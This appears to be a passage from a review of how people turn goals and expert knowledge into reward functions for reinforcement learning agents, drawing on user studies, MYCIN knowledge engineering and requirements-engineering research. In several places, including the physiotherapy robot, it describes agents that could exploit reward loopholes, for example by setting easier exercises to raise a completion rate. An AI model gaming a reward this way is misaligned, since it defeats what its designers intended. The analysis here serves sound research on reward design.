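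Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving taxi that sometimes had to recharge. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward table that should make the machine behave as shown. The reward tables were correct more often than the goals, contrary to what the researchers expected, so the researchers ran two follow-up tests to find out why.

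| Test | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 15 people | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| New videos that showed when a fact stopped being true, 5 people | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts but not for actions, 15 people | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The most common mistake in the goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. People saw the robot pick up the suitcase and listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although it had put the suitcase down by the end. A robot cannot end up both holding the suitcase and having put it down. This kind of entry can still work in a reward table, because the robot can collect points for holding the suitcase and deliver it later.

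The marking also slightly favoured rewards. Four of the 21 reward tables marked correct allowed other behaviour to score as well as the behaviour in the video, whereas incomplete goals were marked wrong. If those four are counted as wrong too, 17 of the 45 rewards were correct, still about twice the number of correct goals.

Rani and colleagues conclude that people can state goals and rewards about equally well. The evidence for this comes from the follow-ups, which had only 15 answers of each kind, and one of them had only five participants. In the main test, people stated rewards much better than goals.

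Rewards took more work to specify, however. People spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward table and 82 seconds on a goal, and they rated the reward tables as more demanding. In the main test, 87% said goals were easier to specify, even though they got far fewer of them right. An engineer therefore can't assume a goal is correct just because it was easy to state.

In the reverse task, another 15 people read a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This is easier than filling in a table, since guessing alone would give 33%, but the result suggests that people who struggle to write an objective can still help check one.

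### Instructions, rules and goals for a household robot

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the numbers because they thought the public would find them overwhelming. Users gave each goal a high, medium or low priority, and the software turned these into 5, 3 or 1 points.

The researchers compared this with other ways of programming a simulated household robot. Each of 409 people used one of four methods on three of ten tasks, such as bringing coffee to someone who could be in any room. All the methods used drag-and-drop blocks. Where the starting conditions varied, a program counted as correct only if it worked in all five random starts tested.

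| What the user writes | Correct programs | Average number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 72% | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 |
| Goals, plus the facts and actions the robot should consider | 51% | 8.7 |

People did best when they told the robot exactly what to do, probably because most of the tasks were short enough to describe in a few steps. Goals worked relatively well when a task had many possible cases. When a toy could be in any room, people who stated only goals wrote more correct programs than those who had to write a rule for each possibility.

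The method that produced the fewest correct programs is the closest to what an engineer normally has to specify. About half of the people whose programs were wrong left out a fact or an action the robot needed. The goals-only method avoided this problem because the software automatically included every available fact and action.

Among people whose goals-only programs failed, 34% had listed intermediate steps instead of the final result. Participants in Rani and colleagues' study made much the same mistake. Both groups wrote down the method they had in mind, as someone might tell a robot vacuum cleaner to follow the skirting boards rather than ask for a clean floor.

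Another 20% had stated goals that made sense to a person but that the robot could not always check. The robot could sense only the room it was in and had no memory, so it could confirm that the toys were gone from the kitchen only while it was there. A new user has no reason to expect this problem, though someone who knows the robot's sensors would.

The percentages probably flatter all four methods, because the researchers excluded 53 people who had finished the study but submitted empty programs.

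### Objectives that people leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers told or showed participants what the agent should do. In practice, someone has to decide that first. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied how completely people can list their own aims for an important decision.

Their first study took four steps:

1. MBA students imagined that they were still choosing a business school and listed every objective that mattered to them.
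2. They read a prepared list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and the choice of optional courses, and ticked those that were relevant to them.
3. They matched their own items to the ticked ones. A broad item of their own could cover several on the prepared list.
4. They ranked the ten most important.

The 62 students who completed the forms correctly ticked an average of 13.6 objectives. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw them on the list.

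The rankings suggest that students had missed objectives that were important to them. On average, students had not thought of four of their ten most important objectives, including 1.4 of their top five. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. Ticking a box takes little effort, however, so some of the ticked objectives might still have had little effect on a real choice.

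The students completed the study in about 15 minutes at a charity event, and some may not have tried hard. But they had all made this decision recently, so they should have found it easier than most people to remember what had mattered. Bond and colleagues ran two further studies, including one with students who were choosing a summer internship at the time. Across the three studies, people left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and they considered the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The researchers report similar results from individual interviews with 12 executives at a technology company.

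A student who forgets to list location as an objective will probably think of it when an offer arrives from a distant city, but an agent given the same list has no later chance to correct the omission.

A later paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), compared several ways to help people list their objectives more fully. Giving people the names of categories of objectives led them to list more, as did challenging them to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing. The extra objectives were no worse than the rest. Other kinds of help, including examples of objectives, made less difference.

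Bond and colleagues trace the omissions to two causes. People may not think broadly enough and miss a whole type of objective, or they may not think deeply enough about a type they have considered. A plant manager might list energy and water temperature but forget equipment wear. Or she might list wear on the chillers but forget the pumps. The heading "equipment" could help with the first omission, and a warning that the list is incomplete could help with the second.

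### Steps that surgeons no longer notice

Experts can also leave things out because they no longer pay attention to them. After enough practice, a surgeon carries out many steps automatically and may not mention them when she explains an operation.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how much knowledge experts leave out when they teach. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same three experts about the procedure to find out how much they had omitted.

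The interviews used *cognitive task analysis*, a set of methods for finding out what people notice, decide and do at work. According to *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, these methods include watching people work, having them think aloud, and asking them detailed questions about past incidents.

In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark state that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The figure comes from a training course description that gives no data for it, so it is only a rough guide.

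There is better evidence that the missing details matter. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* reports that people consistently learn more from teaching materials based on cognitive task analysis than from experts' unaided explanations. In one experiment comparing the two, the researchers found that people learned more mainly because the content was more specific, and less because of how the designers had presented it.

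A reward function usually doesn't need every step of a procedure, because the agent can work out its own steps. So an expert who omits 70% of her decisions hasn't necessarily omitted 70% of her objectives. But the decisions she omits often contain limits and exceptions. In the sepsis records, doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A doctor who does this without thinking about it may tell an engineer that low blood pressure always needs treatment.

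### Weights that give too much to one aim

A complete list of objectives still needs weights, and people tend to pay more attention to some objectives than others. Bond and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people comparing alternatives focused on whatever was most prominent and ignored other relevant information. An expert who sets weights with one striking outcome in mind, such as a recent accident, may give that outcome too much weight.

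An expert who considers every aim can still choose poor weights by judging only how important each aim sounds, because a weight's effect also depends on how much the measure varies. Suppose a householder says that dust matters twice as much as noise, so the engineer gives the cleaner 2 points for each gram of dust and subtracts 1 point for each minute of noise. In this flat, every reasonable policy collects between 38 and 40 grams of dust, but the noise lasts between 20 and 60 minutes. Dust can therefore change the score by at most 4 points and noise by as much as 40, so noise almost entirely determines which policy scores best.

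The householder answered honestly, but the question was too vague. She could have said more precisely whether she would accept 40 more minutes of noise for 2 more grams of dust.

### Designing a reward for one room at a time

When one reward has to work in many situations, fixing the agent's behaviour in one situation often spoils it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each situation and used software to combine the rewards.

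The software treats each separate reward as a clue to what the designer really wants. It considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it calculates how well the robot's motion in every room would score if that reward were the true one:

plausibility = exp(β × score in room 1) × exp(β × score in room 2) × …

Here β represents how reliable the designer is. The software adjusts each factor so that giving high scores to every motion doesn't make a possible reward more plausible. In a new room, the robot uses the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their plausibility.

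For example, one room may contain a vase and a table, and another a person and a table, so the designer only has to balance two things at a time. Because the table appears in both rooms, the software can also estimate how the vase compares with the person.

Ratner and colleagues compared designing rewards separately for each situation with designing them for all situations together. They tested 30 online workers on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm, and everyone used both methods. On the arm task, people used sliders to set four weights, for the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

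Across the two tasks, the separate method took 51% less time on average, and people found it easier. In new situations, it also led to 70% less *regret*, the amount by which the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The separate method still did better when the researchers applied a similar calculation to the rewards that people had designed for all situations at once, so the software's calculation does not explain the whole gain.

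Further tests on the grid used five kinds of terrain. The separate method worked best when each situation contained three or four of them. When every situation contained all five, people had to balance everything at once with either method, and the two did about equally well. With only two, the task was easy either way. The saving in time was clear with five situations but not with three, seven or nine.

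The participants saw the motion they were supposed to produce, so they never had to decide how close an arm should come to someone's head. The method makes it easier to turn a known preference into numbers, but the researchers have not yet tested it with people who are still working out what they want.

### Showing designers where their reward fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses software to choose the situations the designer considers. After each version of a reward, the program looks for the situation in which the designer's next answer would give the most information about the true reward. The current reward often leads to bad behaviour in these situations, because they are where the remaining possible rewards would lead to different behaviour.

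Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' university designed rewards for a simulated car that had to move into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones. They revised each reward over four rounds. Each new situation came from the new program, a random draw, or a formula that picked crowded roads.

The researchers ran seven tests on the finished rewards in new situations, including tests for collisions, driving off the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the program led to the fewest failures. The crowded roads were less useful because they tended to repeat problems the designers had already fixed. In one of the program's examples, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a situation the formula would have rated as easy.

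In some of the situations that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it only just avoided a collision, which a person watching could see was bad driving. The designer can also add a new measure to the reward after seeing such a case, so the method can help with forgotten objectives as well as wrong weights.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used conversation to help people work out what they wanted. Of their 30 participants from the University of Waterloo, 21 judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours behaved respectfully. Each person commented on examples of the agent's behaviour, and a language model then guessed what the person was paying attention to and suggested other things to consider. A language model also evaluated new behaviour on the person's behalf, based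 on the whole conversation.

It matched the participants' judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than a similar system without the guided reflection. However, the participants gave their judgements after the conversation. The conversation may have helped them express views they already held, or it may have changed those views, in which case the model would agree with them more often. People also differed widely over what counted as respectful, so one person's reward could be wrong for another even if the conversation had worked perfectly.

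### From student volunteers to hospitals and plants

None of these experiments had a doctor or a plant operator write a reward function, and most participants were students or online volunteers. A hospital therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own staff would get a reward wrong.

Real projects are easier in some ways. Booth and colleagues' participants worked alone and had one hour, while a professional team has months to work and test the agent, and colleagues who can object. But a hospital has to decide what it wants before anyone can express it in numbers, and a treatment involves far more than four possible conditions.

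These kinds of mistakes also appear in professional work. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. IntelliLung's hourly bonus can produce a higher total when a patient who is doing well stays on the ventilator longer. The students who rewarded each moment of drinking made the same error on a smaller scale.

Bond and colleagues' findings are harder to apply to experts such as doctors. The participants listed aims for their own lives, while a doctor has guidelines and colleagues to remind her of what matters in treatment. But she also has to speak for patients and may not know all their aims. The facility managers at the cooling plants had years of experience and still could not list all their limits in advance.

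Both remedies depend on seeing what behaviour a reward produces. In Ratner and colleagues' arm task, participants could move a slider and watch the resulting motion, and He and Dragan's program has to predict the car's behaviour in thousands of situations. Engineers could use both methods for driving or for a tokamak, where good simulators exist. But the cooling plants had no accurate simulator, and the sepsis researchers had only models built from past records. Such models may misrepresent how a drug works.

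## The generalist between the expert and the engineer

Participants in most of those experiments had to both understand the task and write the objective. In a hospital or a factory, one person usually knows the work and another writes the formula, so somebody has to pass knowledge between them. This job is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, *knowledge engineers* interviewed specialists and turned their answers into computer rules, and requirements analysts still do similar work for ordinary software.

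### How researchers interviewed doctors for MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It was an *expert system*, meaning it reached its conclusions by applying if-then rules from specialists. Such specialists often know nothing about programming, as Davis notes in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, so a knowledge engineer questioned them and wrote the rules.

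Doctors were not used to analysing their own reasoning. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, it was "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew. The researchers learned more by discussing particular difficult patients and asking the doctors to justify each question or decision. These conversations produced individual facts, and each fact became a rule that the doctors could read and criticise.

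One rule from 1974 identifies a bacterium as *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 9 out of 10, if it is rod-shaped and gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain stain), grows without oxygen, was found in the blood and probably entered through the gut. After someone typed in a rule, the program printed it back in standard wording for approval, so they could spot a misunderstanding at once.

Test cases exposed missing and faulty rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes the routine:

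1. The expert suggests a new rule or a change.
2. The knowledge engineer makes the change and reruns old cases.
3. If an old case now comes out wrong, the two discuss it and return to the first step.
4. Otherwise, the expert tries new cases until the program makes a mistake, which starts the next round.

The team kept a library of cases and ran many of them overnight, recording every difference in the advice. They also built a helper program, TEIRESIAS. In an example from *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), an expert notices something wrong with the organisms MYCIN has identified, traces the cause and adds a rule. However, the infectious disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS.

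The builders also had to revise two assumptions. They had expected experts to write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts found it hard to put a number on a rule's certainty until they saw similar rules and could judge the new evidence stronger than one clue and weaker than another. The builders had also assumed that experts didn't need to know how the program combined its rules, but an expert sometimes had to know how a rule would affect the final answer. Booth and colleagues' experiment showed that the same is true of rewards.

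### Why they called it a bottleneck

In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore estimated how long such work took. They built two advice programs with EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical rules. One of them, SACON, helped engineers choose a method for analysing structures such as aircraft wings. The expert spent about two months explaining the task and formulating the rules, and implementing and testing them took about another two months. The first 170 rules took an average of four hours each.

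The second program, CLOT, diagnosed bleeding disorders and took only about an hour per rule to build. But the expert was a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had refined the rules, so CLOT doesn't show that a specialist's knowledge can be collected that quickly.

Conversation was slow partly because the knowledge engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, while the expert had to learn what a rule could express. *Knowledge Engineering* adds that the words experts use with a novice are probably too simple to capture how they solve hard problems. An interviewer who is new to the field may therefore get only a simplified account.

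Bennett and Engelmore made some of their best progress on SACON by acting out the program. The knowledge engineer "played EMYCIN", asking the expert for whatever the program would have needed next and applying each rule as they went. The expert learned how the program worked and thought of more rules. A generalist could similarly play a learning agent, looking for the easiest way to score points and asking the expert whether it would be acceptable.

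MYCIN's builders later concluded that they had underestimated how much intellectual effort it took to build a good set of rules and how much the expert needed to know about the whole system.

### What changes when the behaviour is learned

A requirements analyst, or requirements engineer, finds out what customers need from software and writes it down for the programmers. For a banking program, the analyst can write that nobody may withdraw more than the account holds, and the customer can test the finished program against that sentence. The analyst can never be sure of having heard everything, because customers leave out what seems obvious to them.

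Even a complete conversation doesn't produce a complete description of a learned system. Nobody writes the system's rules, so a doctor can't read and correct them as doctors did with MYCIN's. Nobody can promise in advance how accurate the system will be. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, argue that analysts should instead specify the measures of success, the training data, the personal characteristics the system must not use, and the decisions it must be able to explain. They add that analysts should specify when the system needs retraining, because the world may change after the training data is collected. If the system is an agent, analysts should also specify its reward function.

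Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. One said that customers don't understand the performance measures. Another gave the example of a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors. A program that never reports an error would be right 90% of the time, which sounds good to a customer who doesn't know that the program is useless.

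The data scientist who complained about customers had found that they better understood a measure comparing the model with picking at random. If 15% of people belong to the group a company is looking for, and 60% of those the model picks do, the model does four times as well as random picking. He had also seen models that looked good in development but failed in use because staff had entered the data to satisfy their employer's incentive system, a problem that someone who knew the workplace might have warned him about.

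Vogelsang and Borg conclude that requirements engineers should translate between customers and data scientists. They did not interview requirements engineers or customers, or compare projects with and without such a translator, so their conclusion is a proposal rather than a finding.

### Where requirements get lost

Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Of these, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. Only two were domain experts and none were clients, so the study mostly reflects the engineers' view of the problem.

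Some requirements were unrealistic from the start because clients and managers expected too much. One participant recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that a system would produce no false positives, which the participant knew was impossible. Other requirements never got from the people responsible for the product to those training the model. Modelling teams often received some data and a request to predict something accurately, and had to guess what the prediction was for. One team couldn't tell which data to include because nobody had made clear where the model would be used.

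The requirements that did reach the modelling teams rarely covered more than accuracy, privacy and security. Only two participants from these teams reported receiving any requirement about fairness.

Teams also had trouble understanding what the data meant. Written descriptions were almost never sufficient, and much of the knowledge existed only in people's heads. One participant wished for a week or two with one person who could explain the data, because without constant contact a team misinterprets something and then builds on the mistake. Another reported that labelling companies given the same unclear specification disagreed widely about the labels.

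Thirteen organisations built the model first and fitted a product around it, while another thirteen started with the product. The remaining two developed both in parallel. Nahar and colleagues report fewer problems at these two, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but two organisations are too few to establish a pattern.

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey of practitioners, found similar gaps. Respondents said that project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work. They also reported poor understanding of the business, unclear goals and customers who took little part. These studies mainly concern models that make predictions, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to agents. A vague requirement could do more damage with an agent, because the agent will search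 for any behaviour the wording allows.

### Physiotherapists and a robot for recovering arms

In *Designing Long-Term Interaction for Robot-Assisted Recovery after Critical Injury*, Bettosi, Baillie and Shenkin (2024) consulted experts before writing a reward for a social robot. The robot is meant to choose exercises for people recovering from a shoulder or arm injury and to encourage each person in a way that suits them.

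The researchers began with four workshops for six physiotherapists. They described three imaginary patients at different stages of recovery from a shoulder fracture, and the therapists explained which exercises they would use for each one, how many repetitions they would ask for and how they would measure progress. The therapists then performed the exercises in front of motion-capture cameras so that the robot could later learn to recognise correct movements.

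Another workshop, with seven physiotherapists, covered what happens within a single session. The therapists saw a demonstration of the robot, then wrote comments on models of how therapists instruct, praise, console and push their patients. The paper reports that the first group averaged 5.3 years' experience and the second 14, and that six people attended both workshops. These figures can't all be right, because the seventh person in the second group would need 66 years of experience.

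The researchers themselves translated the results into a design. The table compares some of the therapists' advice with the planned agent.

| What the therapists advised | Where it appears in the planned agent |
|---|---|
| Introduce strengthening exercises only after about week 6 | A rule keeps patients with low ability out of the harder phases |
| Assess progress often | Rewards for doing better than in the previous session |
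| Match encouragement to the person | The patient's social preference is part of the state, and engagement earns a reward |
| Watch for pain and fatigue | No separate place in the state or the reward |
| Don't repeat the same phrases | No separate place in the state or the reward |

The feedback the robot collects from patients could still reflect pain, and the researchers plan to have experts supervise it. But as described, the reward encourages the agent to get more exercises done without directly encouraging it to stop when they hurt.

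The measure of progress may also have a loophole. The high-level reward depends on how the patient's completion rate compares with the previous session's. If that rate is the share of requested repetitions the patient finishes, a patient who managed 10 out of 20 last time has a rate of 50%. The agent could request only eight this time, and if the patient finished them all, the rate would rise to 100% even though the patient had done less.

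A physiotherapist would probably spot both problems if someone described the reward to her in these terms. The researchers plan to build a prototype, consult experts again, test it with simulated patients and eventually run a trial at a community rehabilitation centre. The 2024 paper describes the workshops and this plan but does not report a trained robot.

### Game designers who choose between clips

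*Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a Microsoft Research project on video game characters, from around the start of 2021, in which software did the translating. Designers decide whether a character should creep or charge, but engineers write the code that controls it, and a designer can hardly be expected to write a formula for "stealthy".

The test task was to reach a goal behind two walls. When the agent earned points only for getting there quickly, it scraped along the walls, which no human player would do. When the researchers added a heavily weighted penalty for being close to a wall, the agent stayed too far from the walls. They then showed pairs of short clips and asked which was closer to the desired style. A neural network learned a style score from the answers, and the agent trained on that score together with its original reward.

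Designers would still have had to choose how much weight to give style relative to speed. The researchers replaced this weight with a limit that a designer can understand, such as "reach the goal within 15 seconds". The software gives style more weight while the agent is fast enough and less as the agent approaches the limit. In tests with five limits, the strictest left the agent no time to spare, so it hardly moved away from the walls. Looser limits produced more of the desired style.

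The team got the behaviour it wanted after 50 comparisons. But researchers acted as the designer, and a study with real designers was still to come. They also judged style by the average distance from the nearest wall, although they had said they wanted something more subtle than staying away from walls. The test therefore shows that clips can convey a preference an engineer could have written as a number, but not that they can convey "stealthy".

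They added the style score using the safe form of reward shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best if the formula is applied exactly. A perfectly trained agent would then ignore style whenever it slowed the agent down. Their agents did give up speed for style, so either the training must have been imperfect or the formula wasn't applied exactly. A designer choosing between clips could not know this, and would need an engineer to explain why longer training might make the style fade.

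### What a generalist can add

Clips and sliders help people express preferences they already have. A generalist can also ask about things that nobody has mentioned. MYCIN's interviewers did this when they made doctors justify their decisions, and a surgeon who no longer notices many of her steps needs someone to ask why she paused. To ask other questions, the generalist has to know what an agent could do with an incomplete goal.

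Some of this skill carries over from one field to another. A person who has seen a cleaning robot, a boat and a ventilator agent earn reward for the wrong behaviour will know to ask a physiotherapist what happens if the robot sets easier exercises. ROGET, a program from 1983, helped experts plan new EMYCIN systems even though it contained no knowledge of their subjects. It used general knowledge, such as the fact that evidence often divides into measurements from instruments and reports from people. Language models can now do some of this interviewing too.

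A generalist may also notice when two specialists' demands can't both be met. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees described such a conflict over personal data. He expected to need about 20 of 100 pieces of information about each person, but couldn't know which 20 before training a model, so he had to ask for consent to use all of them. The legal department then objected that he was collecting 80 he didn't use. The project needed someone who knew enough about both the law and the method to see the conflict before the collection began.

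The generalist's third job is to keep a record that links each expert's statement to a measurement and then to a reward term or a constraint. When several experts began contributing to MYCIN, the builders labelled rules with their authors, supporting literature and, for complicated rules, a written justification. A similar record for the physiotherapy robot would have a blank next to "pain", and someone could ask whether the gap was deliberate. If an engineer later wanted to change a weight, the record would show which expert to consult.

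*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends that documents use terms everyone involved understands, and that each document have a history of changes and a named owner who approves it. It also quotes a practitioner whose team had four machine-learning scientists for every software engineer, which left the engineers little time to help the scientists. In the international survey, the most common place to document requirements was an interactive notebook, a file mixing code and notes that a physiotherapist is unlikely to read.

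### What a go-between can get wrong

Every retelling can lose detail. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, once labelled a printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows", but later wrote that a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." If a doctor hesitates, mentions two exceptions and finally agrees to "9 out of 10", the resulting rule includes the number but may omit the hesitation.

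A go-between can also block the conversation that the specialists need. In some of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the modelling team could ask about data only through the product team, and many questions never got a proper answer. Some modelling teams spoke to clients directly instead. These go-betweens may not have understood both sides, but even a good generalist can be on holiday, misremember an answer or decide that a question isn't worth passing on.

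The most serious risk is that the generalist makes a choice that belongs to someone else. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for patients who are about to get worse, with "as few mistakes as possible". Among 1,000 patients, 100 will get worse, and engineers have two versions:

| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it catches | 90 | 60 |
| Patients it misses | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
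| Total mistakes | 210 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 94% |

A generalist who translates the request as "maximise accuracy" has chosen B, and 30 more patients will get worse without a warning. B may be the right choice if nurses would ignore an alarm that is usually false. But the nurses, doctors and patients have a better claim than the generalist to make that choice, and they may never learn that the generalist made it. Vogelsang and Borg tell analysts to ask whether the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. They also want analysts to assess whether a model's use of certain characteristics is unacceptable discrimination, but an analyst may have no authority to judge that alone.

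Generalists can reduce these risks by letting experts and engineers talk directly and by reading their translations back to the experts, as MYCIN's program did with each new rule. They can also present disputed trade-offs to the people in charge as concrete choices, such as between 30 missed patients and 180 false alarms.

### Training the experts or moving the engineers

A hospital could instead teach its doctors some machine learning. Several of Nahar and colleagues' participants wanted training for clients, mainly so that clients would stop expecting the impossible. A few hours might be enough for that, but writing a reward function takes more training. More than half of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote a faulty reward for a simple task, even though all had studied reinforcement learning. A doctor who has taken a short course may be better at finding faults in a reward than at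 writing one.

A few people become competent in both fields. Edward Shortliffe acted as MYCIN's knowledge engineer, and Clancey also lists him among the doctors whose knowledge the rules represented. Such a person can avoid many misunderstandings, but one doctor's habits may go into the objective without anyone questioning them.

Another option is to place engineers in the field. An engineer who spends two weeks on a ward can see that nurses adjust the doses, or that staff fill in a form carelessly at the end of a shift. The participant who wanted a week or two with someone who understood the data was asking for much the same thing. MYCIN's team also spent a lot of time with the experts trying to understand their wider view of diagnosis and treatment. This takes up the engineer's time, and the lessons may not apply at the next hospital. An engineer who stays long enough may also begin to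 take the same things for granted as the staff do.

These arrangements can be combined. A small project with one doctor and one engineer who talk every day may not need a generalist. A generalist has more to do when a project involves several professions or when the experts can spare only an hour a month.

No controlled comparison of these arrangements appears to exist. The interview studies rely on practitioners' memories, MYCIN's builders describe their own project, and neither the physiotherapy robot nor the game tool had a comparison team. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2022), a review with the same main title as Vogelsang and Borg's paper, calls for more extensive studies of successful and failed projects.

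Even those would leave doubt about the cause, because organisations that can afford a generalist may also have better data and more time. A fairer test would randomly assign experts and engineers to work directly with each other, with a generalist, or after training in each other's field, and would give every team the same total hours. Other experts could then judge the trained agents' behaviour without knowing which kind of team had written the reward.

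## Procedures that turn an expert's judgements into a reward function

A generalist who interviews an expert has to decide what to ask next and when to stop. Several research groups have turned these decisions into procedures that a person or a program can follow. In some procedures the expert compares imaginary outcomes, in others she uses a simple language for stating goals, and the newest rely heavily on language models. Most tests so far have used a formula or a language model in place of a real expert.

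### From reasons to measurements

Shi and Knox present a method that covers every step from a description of a task to a finished formula. They give proofs but no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the method works with real people.

Shi and Knox took their first step, asking why each wish matters, from Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), which advises people to work out what they value before they look at their options. For example, a commuter who starts with time, money and safety, rather than with a choice between the motorway and the ring road, may realise that she could take the train. Engineers have a further reason to start with values, because an agent may find options that nobody has listed, and the reward has to rank those too.

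The next step is to find a measurable outcome for each basic aim. Some outcomes can't be observed during training. A simulator has no passengers, for example, so the agent can't learn from their satisfaction ratings. Shi and Knox suggest measuring a cause of the outcome instead, such as how sharply the car brakes.

### Choosing measures by cause and cost

By this point an engineer may have more measures than she wants. Each costs something to collect, and some overlap. Shi and Knox draw the measures as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and mark the measures that the reward must account for. A measure is *covered* if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. They aim to cover every marked measure at the lowest total cost.

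Suppose a passenger cares about lost working time and missed trains. Trip duration is the only cause of lost working time, but missed trains depend on both trip duration and queues at the station. Measuring trip duration costs 1, lost working time 3, missed trains 4 and queues 5.

| Measures in the reward | Cost | Are both concerns covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Trip duration | 1 | No, because queues also cause missed trains |
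| Trip duration and missed trains | 5 | Yes |
| Trip duration and queues | 6 | Yes |
| Lost working time and missed trains | 7 | Yes |

The cheapest selection that works is trip duration and missed trains. For larger graphs, a standard algorithm finds the cheapest selection exactly. The problem is like choosing the cheapest set of valves to close in a pipe network so that no water can flow from any source to any drain.

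Someone still has to supply the causal graph, which is much harder than listing aims. Shi and Knox assume that experts, or perhaps software, can determine what causes what. Some factors also affect each other, as trip time and collisions do in their example. There they keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions, because trip time can be measured first.

### Whether this step rewards means instead of outcomes

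Knox and colleagues advised designers of driving agents to reward outcomes rather than habits typical of good drivers. Shi and Knox agree, and criticise reward shaping for building in people's ideas of how to do a task. Yet their selection step can replace an outcome with one of its causes. For example, distance from other vehicles affects whether a car crashes, and it is also one of the shaping terms in the driving papers.

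The rule that all causes must be covered gives some protection against poor substitutes for the goal. Blood pressure affects survival in sepsis, but so do the infection and the patient's other illnesses, so blood pressure alone would not cover survival in a correct graph. If a doctor left those other causes out of the graph, the procedure would allow blood pressure as a substitute for survival. The agent might then improve blood pressure readings without saving more patients.

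A complete graph can also lead to a bad reward. Suppose that in a simple simulator, speed is the only cause of both trip time and collisions, and is easier to measure than either. The engineer could make speed the only term in the reward, because it accounts for both. But a reward that multiplies speed by a fixed weight favours either the highest possible speed or the lowest, while a reward that includes trip time and collisions can favour a moderate speed, which most people would want. The engineer could use a curved function of speed instead, but to choose the curve she would have to work out how speed affects trip time and collisions, so using speed alone would save her little.

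Replacing outcomes with causes also makes the expert's next task harder. She may be able to say how many minutes she would give up to avoid a hard-braking event. If the reward includes following distance instead, she has to say how many minutes an extra metre is worth, which requires estimating how many hard-braking events it would prevent.

Causes are therefore most useful when the agent can't observe the outcome during training, and the engineer can still check the finished agent against the outcome. Shi and Knox also allow extra shaping terms from further up the graph when the agent has too little to learn from. The engineer should use the safe form of shaping for these terms, because other forms may change the goal.

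### How each answer narrows the weights

The reward is now a weighted sum whose weights are still unknown. Suppose only two costs remain, minutes and hard brakings:

score = −(a × minutes) − (b × hard brakings)

Doubling both weights doesn't change the ranking of trips, so only the ratio b/a matters. This ratio is the number of extra minutes that are as bad as one hard braking.

To find the ratio, the software makes up two trips and asks the expert which is better. Shi and Knox compare this to asking a friend "would you rather" questions. An expert might give these answers:

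| Would you accept… | Answer | What it says about b/a |
|---|---|---|
| 5 extra minutes to avoid one hard braking? | Yes | More than 5 |
| 8 extra minutes to avoid one hard braking? | No | Less than 8 |
| 20 extra minutes to avoid two hard brakings? | Yes | More than 10 |

Every pair of weights is a point in a square, with *a* along the bottom and *b* up the side. Each question is a line through the corner where both weights are zero, and the answer rules out everything on one side of that line. After the expert answers "yes" to 5 minutes and "no" to 8, only a thin wedge remains. With three weights, the square becomes a cube and each line becomes a plane.

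Shi and Knox choose each question so that its line passes near the middle of the remaining region, and either answer removes a large part of that region. With two costs, this is like guessing a number by repeated halving. If the ratio is between 0 and 64 minutes, six answers narrow it to a range one minute wide. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while greater precision requires relatively few more.

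### A contradiction that the procedure would miss

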